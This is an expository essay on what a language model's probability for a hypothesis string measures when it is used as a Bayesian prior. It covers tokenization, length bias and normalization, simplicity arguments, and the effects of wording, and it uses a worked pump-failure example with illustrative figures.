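# What a language model's probability of a hypothesis string measures as a prior

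## How a language model assigns a probability to a hypothesis

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses in light of evidence. It needs a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence is considered. The prior is easy to write down for a throw of the dice, but not for an open question, such as why a machine failed or what rule lies behind a handful of examples, because there are endless possible explanations and no list of their probabilities. Some researchers therefore write each explanation as a sentence and take its prior from a pretrained language model, a program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. This takes little computation and works for any explanation that can be put into words. It is much less clear what the resulting number measures, because language models learn from what people write, and people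 write things for many reasons besides their being true.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, and a hypothesis string is one particular wording of a hypothesis. For example, a mechanic might explain why a pump has stopped by writing "the fuse blew", "the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew" or "the motor seized". These are three hypothesis strings but only two competing hypotheses, because the first two strings make the same claim.

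### Tokens and string probability

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* describes. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of documents, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words usually become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In the sample vocabulary from *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's course on natural language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token, while "beeaaaach" takes several. Vocabularies differ a good deal between models. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI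 model, and 128,256 for Meta's Llama-3-70B. The number of tokens in a sentence therefore depends partly on the model's vocabulary.

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not.

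The probability of a whole string comes from multiplying these next-token probabilities. Let the context, the text before the explanation, be "The pump stopped because". With made-up figures that keep the arithmetic easy, a model might give "the" a probability of 0.2 in that position, "fuse" 0.01 after "the", "blew" 0.3 after "the fuse", and a full stop 0.5 after that. The string probability of "the fuse blew" is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0003. For a string s with tokens t₁ to tₙ in a context c, the general form is

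P(s|c) = P(t₁|c) × P(t₂|c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ|c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability. It requires no assumption about language, because each factor is conditioned on all the preceding text (Smith, 2017, *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*).

Formal definitions end every string with a special stop symbol, and the full stop serves as that symbol in the pump sentence. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) separates the probability of a complete string from its prefix probability, which is the probability that a text begins with those words, whatever follows. Without the full stop, the product for "the fuse blew" would be 0.0006, which would also include the probability of "the fuse blew when water got in" and every other continuation. The two quantities can rank a pair of explanations differently. With the stop symbol, the probabilities of all possible strings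 add up to 1, as Smith's definition of a language model requires, so one string's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls.

In practice, researchers work with logarithms. If each token in a 400-token string has a probability of one in ten, the string has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is smaller than any positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of negative numbers that a computer can easily store. It also keeps the ranking of strings the same, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises. The natural logarithm of a string's probability is called its log-probability and is measured in nats. If two strings differ by 2.3 nats, one is about ten times as probable as the other, and a difference of 4.6 nats means about a hundred times.

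The three pump strings might come out as follows, the full stop counting as a token:

| Hypothesis string | Tokens | String probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fuse blew | 4 | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| the motor seized | 4 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew | 10 | 0.0000000003 | −21.9 |

The two short strings differ by 1.1 nats, a factor of three in probability. The two wordings of the fuse hypothesis differ by 13.8 nats, a factor of a million.

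### What a base model learns to match

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or please users. At each position in a very large collection of text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average negative logarithm of this probability. This average, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the source of the text. For example, if 30 of every 100 writers who get as far as "the fuse" continue with "blew", the best probability for "blew" is 0.3. A higher value would improve the model's total score on those 30 cases by less than it worsened the total on the other 70.

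Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, therefore class pretraining as distribution estimation, the statistical task of recovering the process that generated some data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Smith illustrates the target with a toy "creepy" language model, which gives each sentence its share of the training sentences, so a sentence that occurs 3 times among 10,000 gets 0.0003. It is creepy because it can only repeat what it has seen, and every new sentence gets zero. Smith shows that estimating each next-word probability by counting and then multiplying along the sentence gives the same share. A neural network also assigns probability to sentences that nobody has written yet, which makes it useful for scoring new explanations, but its training moves its probabilities towards the same quantity, the frequency of a string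 in text of a certain kind.

This target does not depend on whether the text is true. Kalai and colleagues note that a training corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths. A model that matched it perfectly would produce them as often as the corpus does.

Later stages of training change what the model's probabilities represent. Wagner and Abend note that instruction tuning fits the model to a set of helpful responses, whose distribution may differ from that of the original text, and that reward-based tuning favours the highest-scoring outputs, with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. A chat model's probabilities are therefore a mixture that is hard to interpret, while a base model's at least estimate the distribution of its training text.

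### Bayes' rule and the place of the prior

For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes' rule has the form

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior. P(D|H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H|D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses under consideration, and dividing each product by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Because P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels when we compare two of them, so the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their likelihoods times the ratio of their priors.

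A researcher writes the hypothesis as a string s and uses the model's P(s|c) in Bayes' rule in place of P(H), the prior probability that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose someone presses the pump's start button and the motor makes no sound. The chance of silence might be 0.9 with a blown fuse and 0.3 with a seized motor, which usually hums, so the likelihoods favour the fuse by three to one. The string probabilities of the two short wordings also favour it by three to one, so the posterior odds are nine to one. On the logarithmic scale, the prior and the evidence each add 1.1 nats. The prior here is the probability before the button test. The context already states that the pump has stopped, so counting the stoppage again as evidence would be a mistake.

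A prior matters most when the likelihoods don't distinguish between hypotheses. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) illustrates this with a short sequence of numbers. One hypothesis is that they are consecutive even integers, and another is that they follow a more complicated rule that generates the same first four values. Both fit the data perfectly, so only the prior can separate them.

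The prior sometimes has to outweigh the likelihoods. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, modelled the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong to it. After the single example 16, the concept could be "powers of two" or "evens", but also "97 and 16". Ellis's likelihood assumes, apart from a small allowance for noise, that the examples are drawn at random from the concept's members between 1 and 100. The probability of drawing 16 is then one half for "97 and 16", which has two members, one seventh for "powers of two", which has seven, and one fiftieth for "evens", which has fifty. Since "97 and 16" has the highest likelihood, it ranks last only if its prior probability is low enough to outweigh that advantage.

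Ellis used a language model, Codex, to propose concepts in English, and a Python translation of each concept determined which numbers belonged to it. A second language model, CodeGen 350M, supplied the log-probability of each English description, which served as the log prior. Ellis weighted each distinct concept by its prior times its likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals, this "pretrained prior" predicted human judgments fairly well. A prior that Ellis fitted to the human judgments predicted them better, which suggests that the text model's ordering of the concepts was useful but quite different from people's. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) use the same construction for latent-variable inference in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. They treat a chain of reasoning as the hidden variable and call its string probability the "conditional prior".

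Other work on hypotheses in natural language avoids scoring the text with a model. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, use a language model to propose hypotheses but define the prior by hand to favour short descriptions. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, use the model's distribution over text as their prior but only sample from it. They consider the prior probability of a complete hypothesis intractable to compute. When one of their two algorithms decides whether to replace an old hypothesis with a revised one, it drops the ratio of priors and compares only likelihoods. The model still influences that algorithm's result through the hypotheses it proposes.

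Language models have long been used as priors, and in their first use, speech recognition, it was not a problem that two wordings of the same event could get different probabilities. Lafferty and Suhm, in *Cluster Expansions and Iterative Scaling for Maximum Entropy Language Models*, describe speech recognition as Bayesian decoding, in which the sounds are the data, the speaker's words are the hypothesis, and the language model is the prior over word strings. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) similarly uses a language model as a prior over strings, to generate fluent text with a given sentence structure. When the question is what somebody said, "The fuse blew" and "a fuse has blown" are different hypotheses, and the prior should distinguish them. They are the same hypothesis when the question is why a pump stopped, so the prior then has to be over what happened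 to the pump.

### Mention and wording

The gap between the two questions has a simple mathematical form. A writer who produces a string expresses some meaning in some wording. The probability of the string is therefore a sum over all the meanings m that it could carry, each term being the probability that the writer expresses m times the probability of choosing this string to express it. When the string is unambiguous in its context, as "the fuse blew" is when the talk is of a pump, the sum has a single term:

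P(s|c) = P(m|c) × P(s|m, c).

P(m|c) is the mention probability, the probability that a writer in context c expresses the meaning m in any wording. P(s|m, c) is the share of those writers who choose the exact string s to express it.

In the pump example, suppose a blown fuse has a mention probability of 0.006, and one in twenty of the writers who mention it write "the fuse blew". The probability of that string is then 0.0003, as before. If a seized motor has a mention probability of 0.004, and one in forty of the writers who mention it write "the motor seized", the probability of that string is 0.0001. The first string is three times as probable because writers mention the fuse 1.5 times as often and are twice as likely to use that wording when they do. The ratio would also be three if writers mentioned the motor twice as often as the fuse, but those mentioning the fuse were six times as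 likely to write "the fuse blew" as those mentioning the motor were to write "the motor seized", so the mention and wording probabilities can't be recovered from the string probabilities alone.

In their work on grammaticality, Hu and colleagues start from a similar sum over messages. They count the choice between equivalent phrasings as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express two messages in their scheme but one meaning here. Their examples still show that what a string expresses can strongly affect its probability. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", since writers mention a man far more often than a person called Cordelia. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", which they attribute to people seldom writing about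 several moons.

Neither the mention probability nor the wording probability is the probability that m is true. Wording has no direct bearing on whether m is true. The mention probability is more closely related, because people write about what happens. But if mechanics log seized motors and replace blown fuses without noting it down, seized motors will be overrepresented in the workshop log. Wagner and Abend distinguish a distribution over words from a distribution over the world, and the mention probability still belongs to the first.

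### Three tests for a prior over hypotheses

A hypothesis's prior probability should not depend on its wording, since a longer description of a blown fuse doesn't change whether the pump's fuse blew. Raw string probability violates this requirement. If the hypothesis is worded "the fuse blew", the posterior odds after observing that the motor is silent are nine to one in favor of the fuse. Changing the wording to "the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew" shifts those odds to about 110,000 to one in favor of the seized motor.

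It should also obey the axioms of probability. No hypothesis has a negative probability, hypotheses that exclude each other and cover every possibility total 1, and no hypothesis is more probable than something it implies. String probabilities satisfy these axioms as probabilities of strings, because a writer can produce only one complete string in a given place. But the hypotheses that two different strings state can both be true. If the fuse blew, then an electrical part failed, so "an electrical part failed" must be at least as probable as "the fuse blew". Yet the vaguer sentence may well be the less probable string, since a writer who knows that the fuse blew will usually say so. One could treat indifference to rewording as a consequence of the axioms, because two sentences that imply each other must be equally probable. It is still worth testing separately, because scores can ignore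 wording and fail to add up to 1.

The remaining requirement is that the prior track plausibility, meaning how likely a hypothesis is to be true given background knowledge, regardless of its wording. A prior that assigned one tenth to each of ten mutually exclusive explanations would satisfy the axioms and be unaffected by rewording, but it would contain no information about pumps. A language model's probabilities do contain such information, which must come mainly through the mention probability, because the probability of a particular wording is conditional on the meaning.

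## Length and length normalization

The two wordings of the fuse hypothesis, "the fuse blew" and "the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew", differed in probability by a factor of a million. Nearly all of that gap comes from length. The short wording has four tokens and averages 2.0 nats of surprisal per token, while the long one has ten tokens and averages 2.2.

### Why longer strings score lower

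Each token multiplies the probability of a string by a number below 1. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that the function that produces these numbers never outputs exactly 1, so even an easily guessed word makes the string a little less probable. A very predictable word might lower the log probability by 0.1 nats, and a surprising one by 8 or 10.

Adding tokens to the beginning of a string can never make it more probable. But the probability of a complete string also includes the probability of the stop symbol, so a longer string can be more probable than a shorter one that breaks off in an odd place. "The United States of America" with a full stop is more probable than "the United States of" with a full stop, because hardly anyone stops there. Between two finished explanations, the one with more tokens usually has the lower probability, because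 its writer had more chances to write something else.

Some longer explanations should have a lower probability because they make more claims. "The fuse blew and the motor seized" can't be more probable than either of its two claims alone. But extra words lower a string's probability even when they add no claim.

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem when they were using Bayes' rule. In 1990, Brown and colleagues used a language model as the prior over English translations, as in speech recognition, and multiplied it by a likelihood. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) quotes Brown and colleagues' complaint that with this product "short English strings are improperly favored over longer English strings". Designers of such systems eventually added a bonus for each word.

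### Scoring one string and sampling many

A model can give each long string a lower probability than a short one and still produce text of the right length. Suppose it gives the two-word answer "blown fuse" a probability of 0.02 and spreads 0.9 evenly over 9,000 ten-word explanations, so that each gets 0.0001. The short answer is 200 times as probable as any one of the long ones. But if we sample from the model, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, about nine out of ten samples will be ten words long.

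Since training moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, the total probability of all strings of a given length should come close to the share of real texts with that length. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, checked this for translation between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. The lengths of sampled translations matched those of human translations reasonably well, while beam search, the usual method of searching for a highly probable translation, mostly gave shorter ones. They also found that the probability was spread over a great many translations. For English to German, all 1,000 samples were different for 37% of the held-out sentences.

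Long strings are therefore at a disadvantage when we compare single strings, as a method does when it uses string probability as a prior. The particle method of Zhang, Lian and Li draws hypotheses from a model without scoring their text, so it doesn't penalize long explanations as a group.

### When the most probable output is empty

The best-known demonstration of length bias comes from Stahlberg and Byrne, who wanted to find the translation to which their model assigned the highest probability. Beam search can miss it because it keeps only a few candidates at a time. Every added token lowers a translation's score, so once a partial translation scores below the best complete one found so far, their search can drop all its continuations. This made exact search feasible for 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German.

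The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. With a stronger model, the overall figure was still 25.8%. Beam search with ten candidates never returned the empty string, but only because the search missed the most probable translation more than half the time. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were only slightly longer than that limit.

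Those were translation systems of 2018, and part of the effect came from how engineers had built them. Shi and colleagues identified two causes. One is label smoothing, a training technique that reserves some probability, a tenth in their case, for tokens other than the correct one. Without it, their German-to-English model gave a correct translation a log probability of about −0.40 nats per token, or −8.0 for 20 tokens, which is higher than the empty string's −8.94. With it, the correct translation dropped to about −10.2, below the empty string's −9.41. The other cause is that sentences of every length end with the same stop symbol, so the model learns to give that symbol some probability at every position, including the first. When Shi and colleagues used a different stop symbol for each length, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse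 Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that label smoothing usually made the problem worse, and that the problem was much smaller in models able to give a token a probability of exactly zero.

The problem can arise even in a model that has learned its data perfectly, so better engineering doesn't remove it entirely. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show this with a calculation. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. Other tasks, such as writing the abstract of a scientific paper, have far more good answers. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, each has such a tiny probability that a bad output is the most probable one even if only one example in a trillion is bad. Sampling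 from this model would still almost never produce a bad output.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta. The empty string was its most probable response to 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When the base model's most probable response was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. But when the researchers fixed a translation model's output length, the most probable string of that length was nearly always fluent and relevant, if that length allowed a full sentence.

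Ranking answers by string probability works poorly for open questions such as "Why did the pump stop?", because they have many acceptable answers in many wordings. A fixed list of explanations won't include the empty string, but the shortest explanations on the list still have an advantage. Searching all possible explanations for the most probable string would work even less well. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation, cites evidence that such a string is often unlike the text the model typically produces.

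### Dividing by length

The common remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-probability of a string by its length. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) defines one version that divides by the number of tokens and another that divides by the number of characters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a third, which divides by the number of bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A character in plain English text takes one byte, and an accented letter usually takes two.

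The choice of unit matters because a model's vocabulary determines how many tokens a word has. Suppose a vocabulary splits a rare twelve-letter part name into four tokens. The first has a log probability of −9 nats, and the other three have −0.1 each because little else could follow. The whole name has a log probability of −9.3, or about −2.3 per token. A common four-letter word that is a single token with a log probability of −4 has a lower per-token average, although it is about 200 times as probable as the part name. Another vocabulary might have a single token for the part name, and its average would then be −9.3. Dividing by characters or bytes avoids this dependence on the vocabulary.

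A small example with made-up figures shows a more basic weakness that all three versions share. String A has 4 tokens and a log-probability of −12. String B states a different hypothesis in 12 tokens and has a log-probability of −24. "Filler" means predictable words that add nothing to the claim and each lower the log-probability by 0.5 nats.

| String | Tokens | Log-probability (nats) | Average per token |
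|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −12 | −3.0 |
| B | 12 | −24 | −2.0 |
| B with 6 filler tokens | 18 | −27 | −1.5 |
| A with 8 filler tokens | 12 | −16 | −1.3 |

A's raw score is 12 nats higher than B's, which makes A about 160,000 times as probable, but B has the higher average per token. Adding six filler tokens to B makes the string 20 times less probable but raises its average from −2 to −1.5. An added token raises the average whenever its log probability is above the current average, so anyone can improve a hypothesis's average by padding it with predictable words. Adding eight filler tokens to A raises its average above even that of the padded B.

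Real text contains a lot of such padding. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured the log-probability of tokens at each position in generated answers and found that, beyond the twentieth token, it rose by about 0.15 nats for every ten tokens. The later part of a long answer is easier to predict, partly because much of the answer is already known, and this raises the answer's average log-probability. Dividing by bytes doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plotted scores against length for HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and found that they were still visibly correlated after dividing by bytes.

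### Why an average is not a prior

Some researchers take the exponential of the average to get a number that looks like a probability. This number is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, about 0.05 for A and 0.14 for B. *LUMOS* (2026), for instance, reports it as a "normalized probability".

Geometric means of token probabilities don't form a probability distribution, because they don't add up to 1 over all strings. Take a model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens that gives each token a probability of 0.02 at every step. Each of the 2,500 possible two-token beginnings of a text has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and these probabilities add up to 1. Their geometric means are 0.02 each and add up to 50. For three tokens the total is 2,500, and it keeps growing with length. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that their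 answer scores are true probabilities under the model only without normalization.

With a fixed list of explanations, this is easy to fix in theory by dividing each score by the total for the list. For A and B alone, that gives 0.27 and 0.73. But adding six filler tokens to B raises its share to 0.82, even though the filler adds no information about the world. *JET* (2026) gives a similar warning about shares computed from raw string probabilities. These shares depend on the wording and length of the answers and on which others are on the list, and they change if the same answer appears twice. Making them add up to 1 doesn't show that they match how often the answers are right.

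Averaging can also break the rule that a hypothesis is never more probable than something it implies. Suppose the six tokens added to B are a further claim that writers often add, such as a usual cause of the fault, instead of filler. The longer string then implies B, so it can't be more likely to be true, yet its average is higher. The raw score ranks the two correctly, since it is 3 nats lower for the longer string.

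Averaging also creates a problem with units. Bayes' rule adds the log prior to the log-likelihood, so both have to be in nats, but averaging divides the log prior by a number that differs from string to string. A's 12-nat lead over B becomes a 1-nat deficit, which evidence favouring A by only three to one would be enough to reverse. Probability theory gives no reason to divide a ten-word hypothesis's log prior by ten before adding the log-likelihood. Stahlberg and Byrne likewise call length normalization in translation a heuristic with no probabilistic justification. In their tests it brought translations to about the right length, but an exact search using it still produced slightly worse translations than ordinary beam search without it.

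Using averaged scores as a prior requires separate evidence that they track how often hypotheses are true, for both long and short wordings. Success on multiple-choice tests, the usual argument for averaging, is weaker evidence.

### Why averaging helps on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, a program puts each answer after the question, computes a score for it and picks the answer with the highest score. Only the ranking within one question matters, so the scores needn't sum to 1. The answers often differ in length for reasons unrelated to which one is right, and the raw score then tends to favor the shortest. Averaging the score over the answer's length can help simply by removing some of this effect.

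*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses one reason to divide a string's log-probability by its length. A model may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step. The right answer loses that amount once per token, so the loss grows with length, and dividing by length roughly makes up for it.

Holtzman and colleagues also raise the possibility that the token count serves as a word-frequency baseline. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. If all tokens were equally frequent, a string's log-probability based on word frequency alone would be proportional to its number of tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens would then compare the string's probability after the question with its probability from word frequency alone. Domain-conditional PMI makes a similar comparison more directly,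 by subtracting one log-probability from another instead of dividing. Holtzman and colleagues add that their explanation requires length and probability to be correlated.

The approximation is worst for filler words such as "of" and "the". They are far more frequent than the typical token, so a true frequency baseline would make little allowance for them. A token count treats them like any other token, which is why padding a string with filler raises its normalized score. *LBR* (2026) raises a related objection for systems that recommend products by generating their titles. Such a system can only generate titles from its catalogue, so some tokens carry a lot of information while others are almost fully determined by the tokens before them. *LBR* argues that corrections that treat all tokens as equally informative therefore don't remove the effect of length.

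The benefit also varies by test. Holtzman and colleagues found that averaging raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 73.5% to 67.0%.

Evaluators have responded by choosing a score separately for each test. To create a common standard, Gu and colleagues compared four scores on ten tests with 15 base models. They chose dividing by the number of characters for five tests, comparing with a baseline for three, and the raw score for two, largely based on which gave the highest accuracy. One of the two raw-score tests has only "yes" and "no" as answers. Dividing by length slightly improved some models' results on it, which Gu and colleagues attribute to "yes" having one more letter than "no", not to better understanding of the questions.

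Recent work still mostly picks a score for each test, as *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) does. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two tests, though not in every setup. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, dividing by bytes gave most models lower accuracy than the raw score when the answers differed only slightly in length. Qian and colleagues compared complete evaluation setups on 26 small models in four languages. They preferred dividing by characters, which won only 55% of comparisons between otherwise identical setups. They judged setups by whether scores improved steadily during training, stood clear of chance and ranked models consistently, not by whether the scores made a good prior.

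For stronger models, evaluators often avoid the length problem by listing the answers in the prompt with letters and scoring only the letter, which is a single token. One could do the same with explanations, but the score would then measure the model's choice from a list rather than the probability of the explanation's text.

### Is a length penalty a preference for simplicity?

There is also a respectable case for favouring shorter strings. Many scientists and philosophers hold that, of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one should have the higher prior. If simpler hypotheses take fewer words to state, string probability includes that preference automatically. Piriyakulkij and colleagues built it into their prior by hand, making short descriptions more probable.

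The defence is stronger when stated in terms of information instead of word count. A language model can be used to construct a code that stores any string in about as many bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. String A would take about 17 bits and string B about 35. On this view, a high string probability means a short description in the best code for English text, and predictable filler adds little to the description's length. Averaging discards the total length and keeps only the length per token.

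The defence works well when one explanation adds a claim to another. "The fuse blew and the motor seized" is more complicated than "the fuse blew", and it is longer and less probable as a string. The penalty is in the right direction, but its size may be wrong because it reflects how often writers add the second claim, not how often motors seize when fuses blow.

The length of a hypothesis in English is an unreliable measure of its simplicity when the hypotheses being compared use different concepts, because length depends on which concepts have short names. Suppose someone sees the years 1996, 2008 and 2020. Both "leap years" and "years that leave a remainder of one when divided by three" fit all three. The remainder rule is simpler by any ordinary count of steps, since checking it takes one division. Checking the leap-year rule takes up to three, because a leap year must be divisible by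 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400. But "leap years" is two words and the remainder rule is eleven, so a language model will almost certainly assign a higher string probability to the more complicated rule.

Averaging might put the simpler remainder rule ahead, because "of", "when" and "by" are easy to predict in that sentence. But that has no more to do with simplicity than the raw score does. A mathematician could also write the same rule as "1 mod 3", which would change both scores without changing the rule.

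Defenders can appeal to a result from algorithmic information theory, but it is little help with explanations that fit in a sentence. The theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however complex the object is, so the choice of language hardly matters for very complex objects. But the fixed amount is the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it can easily exceed the whole difference in complexity between two short hypotheses. String probability also scores the wording that somebody happened to write down, which may not be the shortest available.

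A better reply is that people coin short names for things they often need to talk about, and a list of years compiled by a person is more likely to consist of leap years than of years with a remainder of one when divided by four. In this case, string probability may well give the right ranking. But it does so because people find leap years worth mentioning, not because the hypothesis is simpler, and those two criteria don't always favor the same hypothesis.

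The pump example shows that a hypothesis's length can be a poor guide to the complexity of what it describes. "Sabotage" is a single word, but it describes a complicated story: somebody had a reason to stop the pump, got access to it, knew what to damage and did so without being seen. "A grain of sand got stuck under the valve" takes nine words to describe one small mechanical event. The length penalty counts against the sand hypothesis. If pump mechanics had a one-word name for that fault, most of the penalty would disappear, even though the fault would be no more common.

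## Word frequency, phrasing and fluency

Wording affects a string's probability even when the length stays the same. Where most people write "the fuse blew", an electrician might write "the fuse ruptured". Both strings describe the same fault in four tokens, counting the full stop. In the made-up figures for the pump, a model gives "blew" a probability of 0.3 after "the fuse". If it gives "ruptured" 0.003, the electrician's sentence is 100 times less probable, or 4.6 nats lower. With that wording, the odds after the silent start button change from nine to one in favour of the fuse to about eleven to one in favour of the seized motor.

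### Rare words, stock phrases and spelling

"Ruptured" scores lower partly because it is a rarer word. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". English speakers find the two about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is much rarer than "cat". Technical names usually lower a sentence's probability in the same way without changing the claim, as when a doctor writes "pyrexia" for "fever".

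Formal or specialist wording lowers the score mainly when it doesn't match the text before the explanation. After a page of electrical engineering, "ruptured" may well be more probable than "blew". A short everyday prompt such as "The pump stopped because" makes everyday words more probable.

"Blew" has the further advantage that English speakers habitually use it for fuses. A familiar combination of words is more probable than an unfamiliar one with the same meaning, even if the individual words are equally common. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found moderate correlations between how improbable a metaphorical word was under language models and how novel people judged the metaphor to be. "Sand choked the pump" should therefore have a higher probability than "sand strangled the pump".

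Word order affects a string's probability because the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. "The fuse blew yesterday" and "yesterday the fuse blew" contain the same words. But if the prompt ends in "because", the second version requires the model to predict "yesterday" straight after it, where few writers put that word, rather than after "blew", where it is ordinary.

The effect of a writer's general style is harder to measure. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) found that base models have higher perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on some parties' texts than on others'. Parties differ in topic as well as wording, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. *OPT-Engine* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical modelling problems, treats high perplexity as a sign of jargon, nested constraints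 or unconventional phrasing. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also shows that many different features of a text can produce the same perplexity.

A misspelling can greatly lower a string's probability. The model's vocabulary has no single token for "bleww", so the word is split into pieces, at least one of which will be very improbable. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) included misspellings as a separate variable when using model scores to predict how acceptable people find a sentence.

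The vocabulary also affects the scores of correctly spelled text. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compared ordinary byte-pair encoding with a variant that chooses merges by a statistical test rather than frequency alone. On validation text, the variant reduced perplexity by 13%, from 313 to 271, which is about 0.14 nats per token. But it also split the text into slightly more tokens, and the improvement per character was only 1%, or about 0.025 nats. For a 50-character explanation, that would come to 1.2 nats on average, enough to change its probability by a factor of more than three. Two models can therefore assign somewhat different probabilities to the same hypothesis string because they split text differently.

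### How far apart paraphrases score

In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) measured the spread in model scores across real paraphrases. They used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four human translations into German. Two were ordinary translations, and the other two were rewrites of these by people told to paraphrase as much as possible. Poelman and de Lhoneux scored all four with small language models they had trained on European Parliament proceedings.

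For each sentence, they then sorted the four translations from easiest to hardest to predict. With a model trained only on German, the easiest versions averaged 5.89 nats of surprisal per token and the hardest 7.23. With a multilingual model, the averages were 6.25 and 7.60. The gap was about 1.35 nats per token for both models. At that rate, two 20-token versions of a sentence would differ by about 27 nats, making one several hundred billion times as probable as the other.

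This figure is probably too high for most uses of string probability as a prior. It is the difference between the extremes of four versions, two of which were deliberately worded in less obvious ways. The models were also tiny and tested on a different kind of text from their training data, so their surprisal was high on every version. A large model would predict all four versions better, and the gaps might shrink. Poelman and de Lhoneux expect the absolute values to change with scale but the inconsistency to remain, although they didn't test large models. Even a tenth of the measured spread would be 2.7 nats over 20 tokens, more than the evidence from the start button contributes.

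The spread largely disappears in averages over many sentences. Before sorting, the four sets of translations averaged between 6.43 and 6.64 nats per token. No set was consistently much less probable than the others, but for any given sentence one version could be far less probable than another. Averaging helps when evaluating a model on a whole corpus but not when comparing two explanations of one event, because each explanation is a single string.

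*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give paraphrases similar probabilities, because paraphrases are rarely strictly equivalent. It argues that even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ in meaning. This is a good defence of the models, whose task is to predict text, but it doesn't justify using string probability as a prior. Such sentences differ mostly in emphasis, which has no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true.

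### Acceptability and probability

Linguists have long argued over whether probability is related to grammar. Their work is useful here because they try to remove the effects of length and word frequency from a string's probability. They distinguish grammaticality, the theoretical notion of whether a sentence follows the rules of the language, from acceptability, which is how natural it sounds to speakers. Researchers can measure acceptability by asking people to rate sentences.

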